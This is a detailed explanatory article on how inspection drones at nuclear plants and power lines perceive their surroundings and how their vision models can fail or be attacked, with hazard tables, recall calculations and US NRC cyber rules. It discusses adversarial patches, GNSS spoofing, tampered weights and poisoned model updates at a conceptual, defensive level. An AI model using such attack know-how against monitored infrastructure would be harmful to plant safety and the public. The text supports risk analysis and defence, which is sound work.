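# Resilience of drone vision systems to cyber attacks and faults in nuclear and infrastructure monitoring

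## How inspection drones see, and what resilience means

An inspection drone is an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) that carries cameras and other sensors past equipment that is slow, expensive or dangerous for people to reach. Operators fly these drones inside nuclear plants, along power lines and through tunnels. Many newer designs rely on learned perception, which is software, usually a neural network, trained to identify objects and defects or estimate distances and positions from sensor readings. A resilient drone can absorb a disturbance such as a cyber attack or a hardware fault, degrade gradually, recover and adapt.

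In March 2026 Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings (TEPCO) sent drones into the containment vessel of Unit 3 at Fukushima Daiichi, one of three reactors that melted down after the 2011 tsunami. Each drone weighed 95 grams and measured 12 by 13 centimetres. Operators flew them remotely, one at a time, around debris and broken equipment, according to the Associated Press's *Drone video from inside a Fukushima reactor shows a hole* (2026). TEPCO had planned to start in December, but trouble with drone-related equipment delayed the mission, according to The Japan News' *Inspection via Micro-Drones Begins at Fukushima No. 1* (2026).

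On a remotely piloted flight, the pilot uses the camera picture to work out where the drone is and what lies in its way, then moves the controls. A small computer on the drone turns those movements into motor speeds. After the drone lands, engineers study the same pictures to inspect the site. In Unit 3 the footage showed an opening through which a debris-retrieval device could enter, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s TEPCO Releases Footage from Fukushima N-Plant Reactor* (2026). It also showed a hole in the bottom of the pressure vessel, the steel container of the reactor core. The size of the hole was not known until late August, when a three-dimensional reconstruction from the drone images indicated that it was up to about 3 metres across, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026).

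TEPCO now plans to remove radioactive debris through the hole. Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026), citing the Asahi Shimbun, reports that the finding came from 21 flights and that TEPCO has yet to confirm how the hole formed. The removal plan therefore depends partly on a measurement made from images, and an error in that measurement could cause harm years later, even if every drone landed safely.

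### From camera image to motor command

Software that replaces the remote pilot works in stages. Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of where the drone is and what surrounds it. Planning uses that estimate and the mission to produce a path. Control turns the path into motor commands. The drone then moves, and the next image shows a slightly different scene.

*AIVIO* (Jantos, Scheiber and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete system of this kind from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. A quadcopter circles a power pole and finds its own position relative to the insulators, which hold live wires away from the pole. During the inspection it uses only a colour camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes. Software first warps each image to match the geometry of the simulated camera that produced the training pictures. A neural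 network called PoET then finds the insulators and outputs each one's position and orientation relative to the camera.

The team trained PoET on 100,000 simulated images and then shrank it to fit the onboard computer. The small version processed 50 images a second, compared with 9 for the original. On simulated validation images containing 54,104 objects, the average distance error rose from 3.1 to 3.9 centimetres and the number of missed objects from 1,992 to 2,082. The small version's recall, the share of real objects that a model finds, was therefore about 96%. Shrinking the model reduced its accuracy only slightly in this test, but any safeguard that needs computing time has to share the same onboard computer.

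PoET does not steer the drone directly. Its output goes into an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the drone's motion from IMU readings 200 times a second and corrects the prediction when a camera measurement arrives, in these flights 15 times a second. The prediction of position and velocity follows

$$\dot{p} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = R\,(a_m - b_a - n_a) - g$$

where $p$ is position, $v$ velocity, $R$ the drone's orientation, $a_m$ the measured acceleration, $b_a$ the accelerometer's slowly wandering bias, $n_a$ its noise and $g$ gravity. Since the filter integrates acceleration twice, a constant error $b$ in the acceleration grows into a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$. An error of 0.1 m/s², to take a round number, amounts to 0.2 millimetres between two images and to 5 metres after ten seconds without one. The Klagenfurt drone therefore has to keep an insulator in view,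 and Jantos and colleagues say that it needs a separate safety system for this reason.

Planning starts from one insulator, which the filter treats as a fixed anchor. The software calculates the waypoints of the inspection arc from the anchor's estimated position, so an error in that estimate shifts the whole path. In ten flights around a mock-up pole in an indoor hall, with all processing on board, the position error averaged 13.5 centimetres and peaked at 46. The drone kept 3.3 metres from the pole, so even the largest error left clearance. There were no live wires, and according to the paper, real lines would rule out the exact arc flown. The results show that the drone can plan and fly an inspection path indoors from its own position estimates, but they provide little evidence of how it would cope with wind, glare or an attacker.

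Two onboard computers divide this work. The more powerful one, the companion computer, runs perception and planning. The flight controller stabilises the drone and runs its failsafes, which are preset responses, such as hovering, returning or landing, to a detected failure. *AgiPIX* (Kuruppu Arachchige, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an open design for indoor inspection that keeps safety-critical functions in the flight controller, while the companion computer streams the desired attitude and thrust to it. If the companion computer freezes, the flight controller can still hold the aircraft level. This division helps much less when the companion computer keeps running and sends smooth, well-formed commands based on a wrong position.

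Drone designs differ in how much of a flight depends on a neural network. AgiPIX by default gets its position from lidar (a laser scanner) and an IMU, with no learned model in that step, so a manipulated picture that fools only an image network would not affect the position estimate. In the Klagenfurt drone, the same picture could corrupt that estimate. Results from Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues also suggest that simulators can understate flight errors. On a figure-of-eight course, their simulated drone strayed from the path by 6.4 centimetres (root mean square) and the real one by 14.0, although both ran the same software.

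### Flying the drone and judging the asset

A drone can use learned perception to navigate, by estimating its position and finding obstacles, or to inspect the asset, by finding cracks, hot spots and damaged insulators. A navigation error can cause a collision within seconds, which everyone on site will notice, but an inspection error can leave a crack undetected after a flawless flight, with no sign of it in the flight log. Safe landings therefore don't show that a drone finds defects, nor does high recall on photographs of cracks show that it can avoid a pipe.

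PoET finds insulators for navigation and does not assess their condition, although the word "inspection" can refer to both tasks. *Inspection of critical infrastructure using intelligent drones*, a case study by IDS Imaging Development Systems, which made the Klagenfurt camera, explains that the precise position lets engineers compare pictures of the same insulator from one flight to the next.

In some systems, what the drone detects determines where it flies. In *Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV* (2026), a drone circles a transmission tower for which it has no map. A neural network draws boxes around insulators in the camera image, and software locates each insulator from the lidar points that fall inside its box. In a real-world experiment, the mean error was 0.16 metres horizontally and vertically. The drone then flies closer to take detailed pictures. If the network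 missed an insulator, the drone would take no close-up of it, and later analysis of the close-ups could not make up for the omission.

Analysis often happens off the aircraft, after the flight. POWER's *77 Miles, One Drone* reports that in February 2026 the Florida company Censys Technologies inspected 77.7 miles of transmission corridor in a single mission, then processed 140 gigabytes of lidar data and photographs in under five hours to find vegetation too close to the wires. In the radiation surveys described in World Nuclear News' *New drone for mapping radiation in nuclear plants*, engineers map dose rates along the flight path after landing and replay them over the video. Working afterwards gives people time for a second look, but it also adds file transfers and office computers as places where data can go wrong.

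### How autonomous current inspection drones are

At nuclear sites, people usually fly the drones and judge what they record. In 2023, the British nuclear site Sellafield first flew the Elios 3, an indoor drone made by the Swiss company Flyability, with a lidar scanner. The pilot had eight minutes of battery to enter a cramped area, map it and get out. The building plans were decades old, and the pilot met unexpected obstacles, DRONELIFE (2023) reported. Sellafield puts two pilots on every flight because even a short one demands extreme concentration. Design software turned the scan into a 3D model, which engineers could use to design scaffolding for unblocking a pipe, according to World Nuclear News' *Drones put into use at Sellafield site*. On the next flight, the drone carried a radiation monitor, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Sellafield marks two flight firsts in the use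 of drones*.

Piloted drones of this type are common. A Flyability sales executive told Nuclear Engineering International that over 80% of US nuclear operators use the company's indoor drones, though nobody outside the company appears to have checked this figure. The drones also go into harsh places. In *Mission Results*, Young, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype Elios 3 with lidar and a dosimeter for mapping a confined space with very high radiation. Flyability had earlier claimed ten-minute periods of operation at 8 sieverts per hour for its first Elios, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2018).

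*Nuclear Environments Inspection with Micro Aerial Vehicles* (2019) describes an attempt to build a fully autonomous drone for the inside of a damaged containment vessel. The resulting 236-gram quadcopter mapped its surroundings and planned its path on board. It avoided obstacles 25 centimetres across in a full-scale mock-up, according to VentureBeat's *Quadcopter can inspect damaged nuclear reactors without putting workers at risk* (2019). Seven years later, TEPCO used remote control inside the real vessel at Fukushima.

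AgiPIX has flown in the disused Zwentendorf nuclear power station in Austria, where it built a map. Even in this one design, the degree of autonomy varies by mode, so a claim of autonomy is hard to interpret without knowing which mode was used. The operator can command velocities directly, set a goal and let the software avoid obstacles, have the drone follow waypoints, or let it explore by heading for the nearest edge of the known map.

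The Emirates Nuclear Energy Company, which runs the four-reactor Barakah plant, announced in January 2026 that it would test autonomous drones with two Abu Dhabi research bodies, the Technology Innovation Institute and ASPIRE. The statement carried by Zawya describes a proof of concept for routine and on-demand perimeter patrols, which are a security task rather than an inspection of reactor equipment. The company says it will validate the technology before considering operational use. The announcement included no results, so autonomous patrol is still a goal.

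The Czech firm Fly4Future claims more for the indoor drone it sells, RoboAid, which it says flies without a pilot or satellite navigation and supplies data for automated searches for corrosion, cracks and leaks. According to Metro.cz's *Autonomní létající robot k inspekci vnitřních prostor*, which carries the company's own account, Fly4Future tried the technology in a project to develop inspection at the Temelín nuclear plant. The account gives no error rates. No operator in these cases has reported a drone that both flies itself through a working nuclear plant and judges the equipment without a person. The pilot at Sellafield provided part of that system's resilience by working around unexpected pipes, and a design without a pilot needs another source of that resilience.

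### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers describe a breakdown as a chain of fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause, for example a flipped bit in the memory that holds a neural network's parameters. An error is the wrong state that results, such as the network placing an insulator half a metre from its true position. A failure occurs when the system no longer does its job, for example when the drone hits the pole or photographs empty sky. Some faults cause no error, such as a flipped bit in a parameter that hardly affects the output. Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) call these "sleeping faults" in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*.

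Researchers define faults, errors and failures differently. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of systems that join computers to physical machinery, defines a fault as a deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal, an error as a deviation in the estimated state, and a failure as the breach of a safety or mission requirement. The harmless flipped bit may not count as a fault under that definition, so fault counts from different studies may not be comparable. Bulusu also treats an attack as a fault that someone causes deliberately, while Moskalenko and colleagues list attacks, faults and drift (a change in the data after training) as separate threats.

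"Error" can also be confusing because it has another meaning in machine-learning theory. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, that it means the gap between the function a model has learned and the one it should have learned. A network with every bit intact still has error in this sense, and it can miss a crack without any hardware fault.

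Other terms recur in work on drone safety and security:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| mAP (mean average precision) | a detection score from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects and false alarms |
| Adversarial patch | a printed pattern optimised to make a vision model err |
| GNSS spoofing | false satellite-navigation signals that give a receiver a wrong position or time |
| Poisoning | tampering with training or update data so that the resulting model errs |
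| Fault injection | causing a hardware or software fault on purpose, as a test or as an attack |
| Bit flip | a stored or processed 0 that becomes a 1, or the reverse |
| Single-event upset | a bit flip caused by one energetic particle |
| Silent data corruption | a wrong computed value that raises no error message |
| Total ionizing dose | the radiation energy a component has absorbed over its life, in gray |
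| Runtime monitor | a check during flight that raises an alarm when values leave their expected range |
| Common-cause failure | one cause that disables several supposedly independent units together |
| Assurance case | a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use |

### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to maintain performance during a disturbance. Resilience includes robustness and also covers what happens when performance drops. Suppose low sun blinds the camera of a drone inspecting a power pole. The drone absorbs the disturbance if its filter rejects a few bad measurements and relies on the IMU in the meantime. If the glare persists, it degrades by abandoning the close-ups and using satellite navigation to back away. It recovers when it finds the insulators again and resumes the inspection. It adapts when engineers add images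 with glare to the training data before the next flight.

Moskalenko and colleagues divide resilience slightly differently, into four stages taken from a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report on natural disasters: plan and prepare, absorb, recover, and adapt. They place graceful degradation in the absorption stage, as an ordered set of reduced states that designers fix in advance. For an aircraft it should be treated separately, because choosing which function to give up first is a safety decision. Their examples for neural networks include switching to a simpler model when conditions change suddenly and falling back on a coarser answer. An inspection model could, for instance, report "damaged insulator" when it cannot tell a crack from a burn.

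Their taxonomy comes from a review of AI systems in general, and on a drone its stages have very different time limits. If the drone has eight minutes of battery, absorbing and degrading have to work within seconds, and recovery in flight is worth trying only if it is quick. Adaptation can wait until the drone has landed, and probably should. Moskalenko and colleagues warn that an attacker can feed a continually learning model false data that imitate a real change in the environment, and that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish the two.

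Many papers use "resilience" more narrowly. Moskalenko and colleagues found that some authors call a network resilient when it withstands adversarial attacks, while others mean only that it tolerates injected faults. Bulusu asks for more than either, including enough visibility for operators to understand why a failure happened. If developers test a vision model only by flipping bits in its memory, they can show that it tolerates faults, but not that the drone can back away from the pole, find the insulator again and finish the inspection.

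## Listing the failures, attacks and consequences

Before testing an inspection drone, a team needs a list of what can go wrong, what could cause it and how much harm would follow. The team chooses its tests from this list, so if the list leaves out tampered model updates, for instance, the team will probably never test for them.

### Starting from the decision

The list starts with the decisions that people or software make from the drone's output. For each decision, the team asks how soon it will take effect and whether anything else would catch an error first. A decision to steer around a pipe takes effect within seconds, and only another sensor or an alert pilot could correct it. Removing debris from Fukushima's Unit 3 will take years, so engineers have time to measure the hole again, but they would need a reason to doubt the first measurement.

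A site's own rules can give a small error serious consequences. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes fictional cases for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, including one in which a small reactor powers a military base. If the reactor's monitoring sensors raise more than five anomalies in an hour, the operators must put it into a low-power safe mode and call in a security team. An attacker could therefore disrupt the base's power supply by causing enough false alarms, even though the sensors don't control anything. A drone's hazard list should also include false defects, especially at a site where a worker must enter a radiation area to check each reported defect.

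The team then goes through the drone part by part. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) sorts the threats to civilian drones by hardware, software, communication link and sensors, which makes a useful checklist. Its description of a drone's parts includes the camera and lidar but not the neural network that interprets their readings or the data used to train it. An inspection team has to add both, along with the office computers that process pictures after the flight.

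### IMECA column by column

Intrusion modes, effects and criticality analysis (IMECA) lists attacks in a table, where each row traces one attack from its source to its consequences. It adapts an older engineering method, failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which does the same for parts that fail.

Illiashenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection*, split IMECA's column for effects in two, so that analysts can see which security breaches could cause physical harm. They call this security-informed safety variant SISMECA and apply it to ships, satellites and drones. One of their rows covers a surveillance drone under GPS jamming, in which an attacker blocks the satellite signals:

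| Column | What it records | Entry for the jammed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who or what might cause harm | Hacker centres |
| Vulnerability | The weakness that makes the attack possible | Weaknesses in the navigation system |
| Attack | What the attacker does | GPS jamming |
| Effect on security | What the owner loses | Control of the drone |
| Effect on safety | The physical harm that could follow | Damage caused by an uncontrolled drone |
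| Probability | How likely the attack and its effect are | Medium |
| Severity | How bad the effect would be | Medium |
| Recovery | How much time and money it takes to recover | Low |
| Criticality | The overall rating | Medium |
| Countermeasure | What would lower the rating, and who must do it | Security measures, safety measures or both |

The overall rating combines three of the others:

$$\text{criticality} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity} \times \text{recovery}$$

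A low recovery rating means that recovery is quick and cheap. The ratings are words, so multiplying them in practice means looking up a cell in a grid coloured green, yellow and red. The work listed in the countermeasure column can fall to the developer, regulator, operator or user.

Unlike IMECA, FMECA has a column for how likely someone is to detect a failure. An analysis of an inspection drone needs this column, because the drone's failure to spot a crack can easily go unnoticed.

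### What the published ratings rest on

Illiashenko and colleagues rate GPS spoofing as more critical than jamming, because an attacker who controls the drone's apparent position can choose where it lands. They give spoofing medium probability, high severity and a high recovery rating, which together make it highly critical. If the developer adds an AI-based intrusion detector, the probability falls and criticality drops to medium.

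These ratings rest largely on expert judgement and use no data from flight tests or on attack frequency. The authors acknowledge that assessors may weigh the same risk differently and reach inconsistent results. In their tables, for example, jamming the drone has medium probability, medium severity and low recovery, and its criticality is medium. A denial-of-service attack on a satellite network has the same three ratings, but its criticality is low once they take recovery into account. There may be good reasons for the difference, but readers can't work them out from the tables.

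Another team can therefore reuse the columns but should not copy the ratings. It also should not adopt the finding that operators' countermeasures reduce neither of the drone's two risks, because the operator at an inspection site can keep people out of the flight area, choose a route with more clearance or order a second survey.

### A worked table for a nuclear inspection drone

The table below lists five hazards, each with an accidental and a deliberate cause, for a hypothetical drone that surveys concrete for cracks. The drone starts outside a reactor building, where it uses satellite navigation, and then enters a room with high radiation, where it relies on its camera and IMU. A neural network flags possible cracks, and engineers look only at the flagged pictures. In the table, "weights" are the parameters that the network learned in training.

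| Hazard | Vulnerability | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause (threat and attack) | Effect on security, if deliberate | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scene | The network errs on surfaces unlike its training pictures | Glare, dust or fresh paint | Someone with access to the wall puts up an adversarial patch | An intruder can influence the findings | Engineers never see a crack, or they investigate a false one |
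| False position | The drone does not cross-check its position | Signals bounce off buildings, or the estimate drifts indoors | Someone within radio range uses GNSS spoofing | An outsider can influence the flight path | The drone hits something or records a crack in the wrong place |
| Corrupted model weights | Nothing checks the weights once the drone has loaded them | Single-event upset or failing memory | Someone with access to the companion computer changes the weights | The drone runs a model that nobody approved | Recall falls while the software seems to run normally |
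| Radiation-degraded camera | The image sensor tolerates a limited dose | Dose builds up over several flights | Someone falsifies dose records, so a worn camera stays in use | Maintenance records become unreliable | Image noise hides fine cracks |
| Tampered model update | The drone accepts updates without proof of origin | The supplier sends the wrong version or mislabels training pictures | Someone poisons the training data or swaps the file during delivery | An attacker controls the model on every drone | All drones miss the same cracks |

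The second half of the table rates each hazard. These ratings are illustrative, and a real team would replace them with ones based on evidence from its own site.

| Hazard | Probability of accident / attack | Severity | Recovery | What might catch the error | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scene | High / low | High | Low | An engineer who also samples unflagged pictures | Photograph each surface from several angles |
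| False position | Medium / low | High | High | The pilot or a second position source | Compare satellite, camera and IMU estimates |
| Corrupted model weights | Low / low | High | Medium | A trial run on pictures of known cracks before and after each flight | Reload a verified copy before each flight |
| Radiation-degraded camera | High / low | Medium | Medium | A test chart that the drone photographs before and after each flight | Set a dose limit for each camera |
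| Tampered model update | Medium / low | High | High | A comparison of the old and new models on the same pictures | Accept only digitally signed updates and keep the old version |

The difficulty of recovering from a false position is rated high because the drone may crash in a room that people cannot enter. After a bad update, engineers would have to recheck every survey made since it was installed. Recovering from an altered scene may take only another flight.

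A crack can go unreported in all five cases, so engineers can't tell what went wrong from the missed crack alone. In *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections*, an INL report, Sample and Eggers (2020) warn that corrupted models can miss cracks in concrete, but they give no measured rate. They list 19 ways machine learning can fail, including attacks, such as poisoning, and accidental problems, such as tilted or noisy images. They say that researchers have demonstrated all the attacks in academic settings but that some would not be viable in operation.

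It helps to record accidental and deliberate causes separately because they call for different responses. A second flight at another time of day will probably find a crack that was hidden by glare. If someone changed the model's weights, flying again with the same model will miss the crack again, and the team also needs to preserve the altered file for investigators. Illiashenko and colleagues name "hacker centres" as the threat in all their drone rows and rely on FMECA for ordinary breakdowns. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Kharchenko, Kliushnikov and colleagues' *Multi-UAV Mission Planning for Monitoring Critical Infrastructures Considering Failures and Cyberattacks* (2021), considers both kinds of cause for several drones monitoring a nuclear plant after an accident.

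### What a fall in recall does to a survey

For hazards that reduce recall, a team can replace the word "high" in the severity column with a number. If a survey area contains $N$ real defects and the model has recall $r$, the expected number of misses is

$$M = N(1 - r)$$

If each survey contains 5 real defects and the model's recall is 0.95, it misses an average of 0.25 defects per survey, or one defect every four surveys. If recall falls to 0.60, it misses an average of 2 per survey. Both recall values are illustrative, and the measured effects of attacks come from the tests of manipulated scenes.

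The same average number of misses can come from very different outcomes. If the model misses each defect independently, the chance of at least one miss rises from 23% to 92%. If instead one cause affects the whole survey, such as a bad update that makes the model fail completely in certain lighting, the model might find all 5 defects in 60% of surveys and none in the other 40%. The average is still 2 misses per survey, but an engineer who finds no flagged pictures may conclude that the wall is sound.

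A second check helps less if it tends to miss the same defects as the first. If an engineer looks at every picture and finds 80% of the defects that the model missed, the expected number of misses falls from 2 to 0.4. In the worked example, engineers look only at flagged pictures, so they find none of the missed defects and the number stays at 2. A second flight would reduce it to 0.8 ($5 \times 0.4^2$) if its errors were independent of the first flight's, but a repeat with the same corrupted weights might not reduce it at all.

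### Threat assessments from national laboratories

INL's assessments give a team more detail about deliberate causes than a rating of "low" or "medium". For each target, Spirito and colleagues (2021) examine how someone could subvert it, then what abilities and resources that would take, and finally which controls would prevent or reveal it. They estimate that an attacker would need at least two months of resources to attack the software in which a supplier develops reactor models.

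They rate the skill needed to feed false sensor data into a reactor's control system as high. A robust model may treat one odd reading as a broken sensor, so the attacker has to coordinate changes to several readings. Attacks on the model itself need only medium skill if the attacker can get access to it or its supplier. Two of the fictional cases involve vision models, one that recognises faces at a secure door and another that watches the lock on a store of nuclear material. The authors had not tested any of these attacks but hoped to do so the following year.

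*Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and INL, bases its ratings on experiments. The researchers built a testbed that imitates a reactor's digital controls, with models that predict malfunctions and choose control actions. They attacked the training data, the live data and the structure of the models, and rated each attack's likelihood and impact. They tested two versions of the system, one built by conventional methods and one with automated machine-learning tools, and found neither inherently more secure. The ratings are still qualitative, and because they concern reactor control, they don't apply directly to a drone's camera. But a drone team could copy the procedure by attacking its own system on a test bench before filling in the table.

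In 2021, Spirito and colleagues expected attackers to need expertise in both machine learning and nuclear plants. But in *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks*, Spirito, Kerby and colleagues (2023) reported that automated tools let someone with little knowledge of machine learning copy a model by querying it. They advise developers to restrict access to training data, keep a record of model versions and watch the weights for unusual changes. All three measures also apply to an inspection drone's model.

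### Subjective ratings, combined attacks and adaptive attackers

The ranking of hazards can depend on how a team converts ratings into numbers. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, accidental camera degradation in the worked table scores 12 and an accidentally altered scene scores 9. If they count as 1, 3 and 10, camera degradation scores 90 and the altered scene scores 100, so the order reverses with the same ratings. A team should try more than one scale and avoid dropping a hazard whose rank depends on the choice.

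"Probability" also has two meanings in the table. The probability of an accident can be a measured rate, such as hardware faults per flight hour, while the probability of an attack is a guess about what someone will choose to do. The access, skill and money an attack requires are easier to judge. Spirito and colleagues (2021) sort attackers into three classes with overlapping budgets. The first class relies on other people's tools and has up to about $10,000. The second writes its own tools and has from $1,000 to about $10 million. The third can plant weaknesses in products before delivery and has from $1 million to $1 billion or more. A site can decide which of these classes it must withstand without estimating how often they will attack.

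Estimates of the skill and time an attack requires can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Estimates such as INL's 2021 figure of two months are therefore probably too high now, although AISI, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, cautions that its evidence does not show how the models would perform against defended company systems.

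Rating attacks in separate rows can also understate the risk of combined attacks. In the drone scenario from Illiashenko and colleagues, jamming cuts the link to the ground station, the drone switches to autopilot, and spoofing then misdirects it, but their table rates jamming and spoofing separately. Suppose each has a 10% chance of success on its own. If they were independent, the chance of both succeeding would be 1%. But if spoofing succeeds half the time once jamming has put the drone on autopilot, the combined chance is 5%.

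Spirito and colleagues (2021) advise defenders to think in graphs rather than lists. Each point in the graph is a state of the system, and each line is a step an attacker could take. For the crack-survey drone, lines might run from a single maintenance laptop to the model file, the flight settings and the dose records. These three targets are in different rows of the table, but protecting the laptop would block a route to all of them.

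Attackers, unlike radiation, can also change their plans when defences improve. If the developer adds a spoofing detector, the team will lower the probability in the false-position row. The attacker may then turn to model updates, so the probability in the model-update row may need to rise. A team that re-rates only the false-position row would then overestimate the detector's benefit. Illiashenko and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also overlook attacks that nobody has yet documented. To find some of these, Sample and Eggers recommend exercises in which nuclear and operations specialists invent unexpected scenarios, and tests in which a "red team" plays the attacker. Both are more useful if the participants can add new rows.

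## Nuclear and infrastructure rules that the drone must meet

The law requires some countermeasures at nuclear plants and on power grids, whether or not the team judges them worth their cost. Few of these laws mention drones, so the site operator has to work out from general wording whether the drone, its ground station and its pictures belong in the site's cyber security programme. The operator also has to separate binding rules from guidance, which describes one acceptable way to comply.

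### The US cyber security rule for nuclear plants

In January 2026 the United States had 55 operating nuclear power plants with 94 reactors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Office of the Inspector General (2026). Their operators must comply with 10 CFR 73.54, a federal regulation that the NRC enforces. The text in force in July 2026, published in the eCFR as *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, covers digital systems associated with safety, security or emergency preparedness, and support systems whose compromise would harm any of those functions. It does not mention drones or machine learning.

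Operators must provide "high assurance" of protection against cyber attacks up to the design basis threat, the NRC's description of the attackers that a plant must withstand. The rule covers attacks that shut systems down and attacks that change data or software, such as tampering with a drone's model or pictures.

If a drone falls under the rule, the operator must apply security controls to it, train the staff and contractors who use it, and plan how to detect an attack, limit the damage and restore the system. The operator must also evaluate any modification before making it. A new version of the crack-detection model would presumably count as a modification, so the operator could not let a supplier install updates automatically.

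### The test for a critical digital asset

Each operator decides which of its devices the rule covers, and NRC inspectors can review its analysis. The NRC published Regulatory Guide 5.71 in 2010 to help operators make this decision. The NRC's *Final Regulatory Guide* (2010) calls the devices and systems that a plant must protect from cyber attack "critical digital assets". A revision added references to industry guidance on identifying these assets, according to the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023).

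The NRC describes the guide as one acceptable way to meet the rule, so operators may choose another. But every operating plant has its own cyber security plan, which the NRC has approved and the operator must follow. Advice from the guide becomes binding at a site whose plan adopts it.

Under the guide, the operator first lists the plant's critical systems. A system is critical if it performs a safety, security or emergency function, or if it could affect, support, protect or provide a path into a system that does. The digital components of these systems are the critical digital assets. A drone's ground station that provides a path into a safety system could therefore qualify, even if the drone is not used for safety work.

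In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to limit the rule to systems needed to prevent core damage and sabotage of spent fuel, or whose failure would shut down the reactor. That change would probably have excluded almost every inspection drone. The NRC (2021) denied the petition, so the rule still covers support systems.

Critical digital assets do not all need the same controls. According to an NRC inspection procedure, the industry document NEI 13-10 streamlined how operators apply controls to many of them. NEI 13-10 allows lighter treatment when staff would notice a compromise and compensate for it before it harmed a safety or security function. Staff may not notice when a crack-detection model misses a crack, so the model would be unlikely to qualify unless the site had another way to find missed cracks.

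### Advisory pictures and required inspections

The table applies the guide's questions to two uses of the same drone. In the first, engineers use its pictures of a concrete wall to decide where to put scaffolding, and a qualified examiner still inspects the whole wall on the normal schedule. In the second, the plant relies on the drone's findings for a safety inspection that federal rules require. The table's answers are interpretations, which an operator would have to defend to NRC inspectors.

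| Question | Advisory drone | Drone that supports a required inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Does it perform a safety, security or emergency function? | No | Not directly, but the plant uses its findings to show that a safety structure is sound |
| Could its compromise harm such a function? | Mainly through a collision | Yes, if nobody else would find a missed defect in time |
| Does it provide a path into a critical system? | Only if the ground station, a cable or a memory card connects it to one | Only if the ground station, a cable or a memory card connects it to one |
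| Probable result | Outside the programme while it stays isolated | Inside the programme, together with the computers that process and store its findings |

The advisory drone can move into the second column without any change to its hardware. If it finds no cracks for three years and a manager then cancels the scheduled examination to save money, the plant now depends on the drone, and the decision to leave it out of the programme no longer holds. Operators should therefore review that decision whenever the use of the pictures changes, when the drone takes on patrols like those planned at Barakah, which would be a security function, or when the emergency plan relies on it to map radiation after an accident.

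The second drone's inspections are meant to find deterioration before the wall has to withstand an accident. If an attacker can erase the findings, the plant loses that protection without knowing it. This is a reason to keep the drone under the rule. An operator could argue that it too is outside, because it has no connection to any safety system and missing a crack does not weaken the wall. That argument is stronger for the model alone if a qualified examiner looks at every picture. Even then, the camera and the computers that store and display the pictures should stay in the programme, because altered pictures would mislead the examiner as well.

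A drone's pictures may need protection even when the drone does not. US law restricts safeguards information, which includes details of a plant's physical security, and a drone that films a building may also record alarms, cameras and guard posts. Current rules allow operators to store such information only on standalone computers, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). A site therefore needs someone to check its pictures for safeguards information before sending them to a supplier's cloud service for automated analysis. The NRC has proposed allowing safeguards information to be viewed over a network, with security controls that keep it off unapproved computers.

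### What the NRC proposed in June 2026

That change is part of a wider proposal that the NRC published in response to an executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the nuclear industry. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 that would remove about 19% of the guide's security controls and give operators credit for good practices they already use. The NRC says the revision concentrates on safety and security rather than general cyber hygiene. Before dropping a control, a drone team would need to check whether any countermeasure in its hazard table depends on that control.

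Applicants for new plants would also be able to choose between 73.54 and a newer rule, 10 CFR 73.110, which scales protection to the consequences of an attack. The NRC wrote 73.110 for plants licensed under its new framework for advanced reactors. The same drone might need fewer controls at a small reactor that could release little radiation than at a large one.

The proposal would also abolish the separate procedure for reporting cyber attacks. No operator has ever used it, because operators report attacks through the general safety and security procedures. A team therefore cannot estimate how often attacks happen by counting reports made under the cyber procedure.

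The comment period on the security proposal closed on 27 July 2026. In October the NRC finalised a separate rule on reusing government test data, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations since the executive order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The security proposal was therefore probably still pending then. Until a final version takes effect, operators have to follow the existing rule and their approved plans.

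### Telling the site's own drones from intruders

The June proposal does refer to drones in its provisions on suspicious activity. Plants already report suspicious aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the NRC would replace "aircraft" with "crewed/uncrewed aviation-related assets". Operators filed 67 reports of drones over or near US nuclear facilities between February 2024 and March 2026, according to *NRC Records* (Moltzen, 2026), which is based on documents the NRC released in October.

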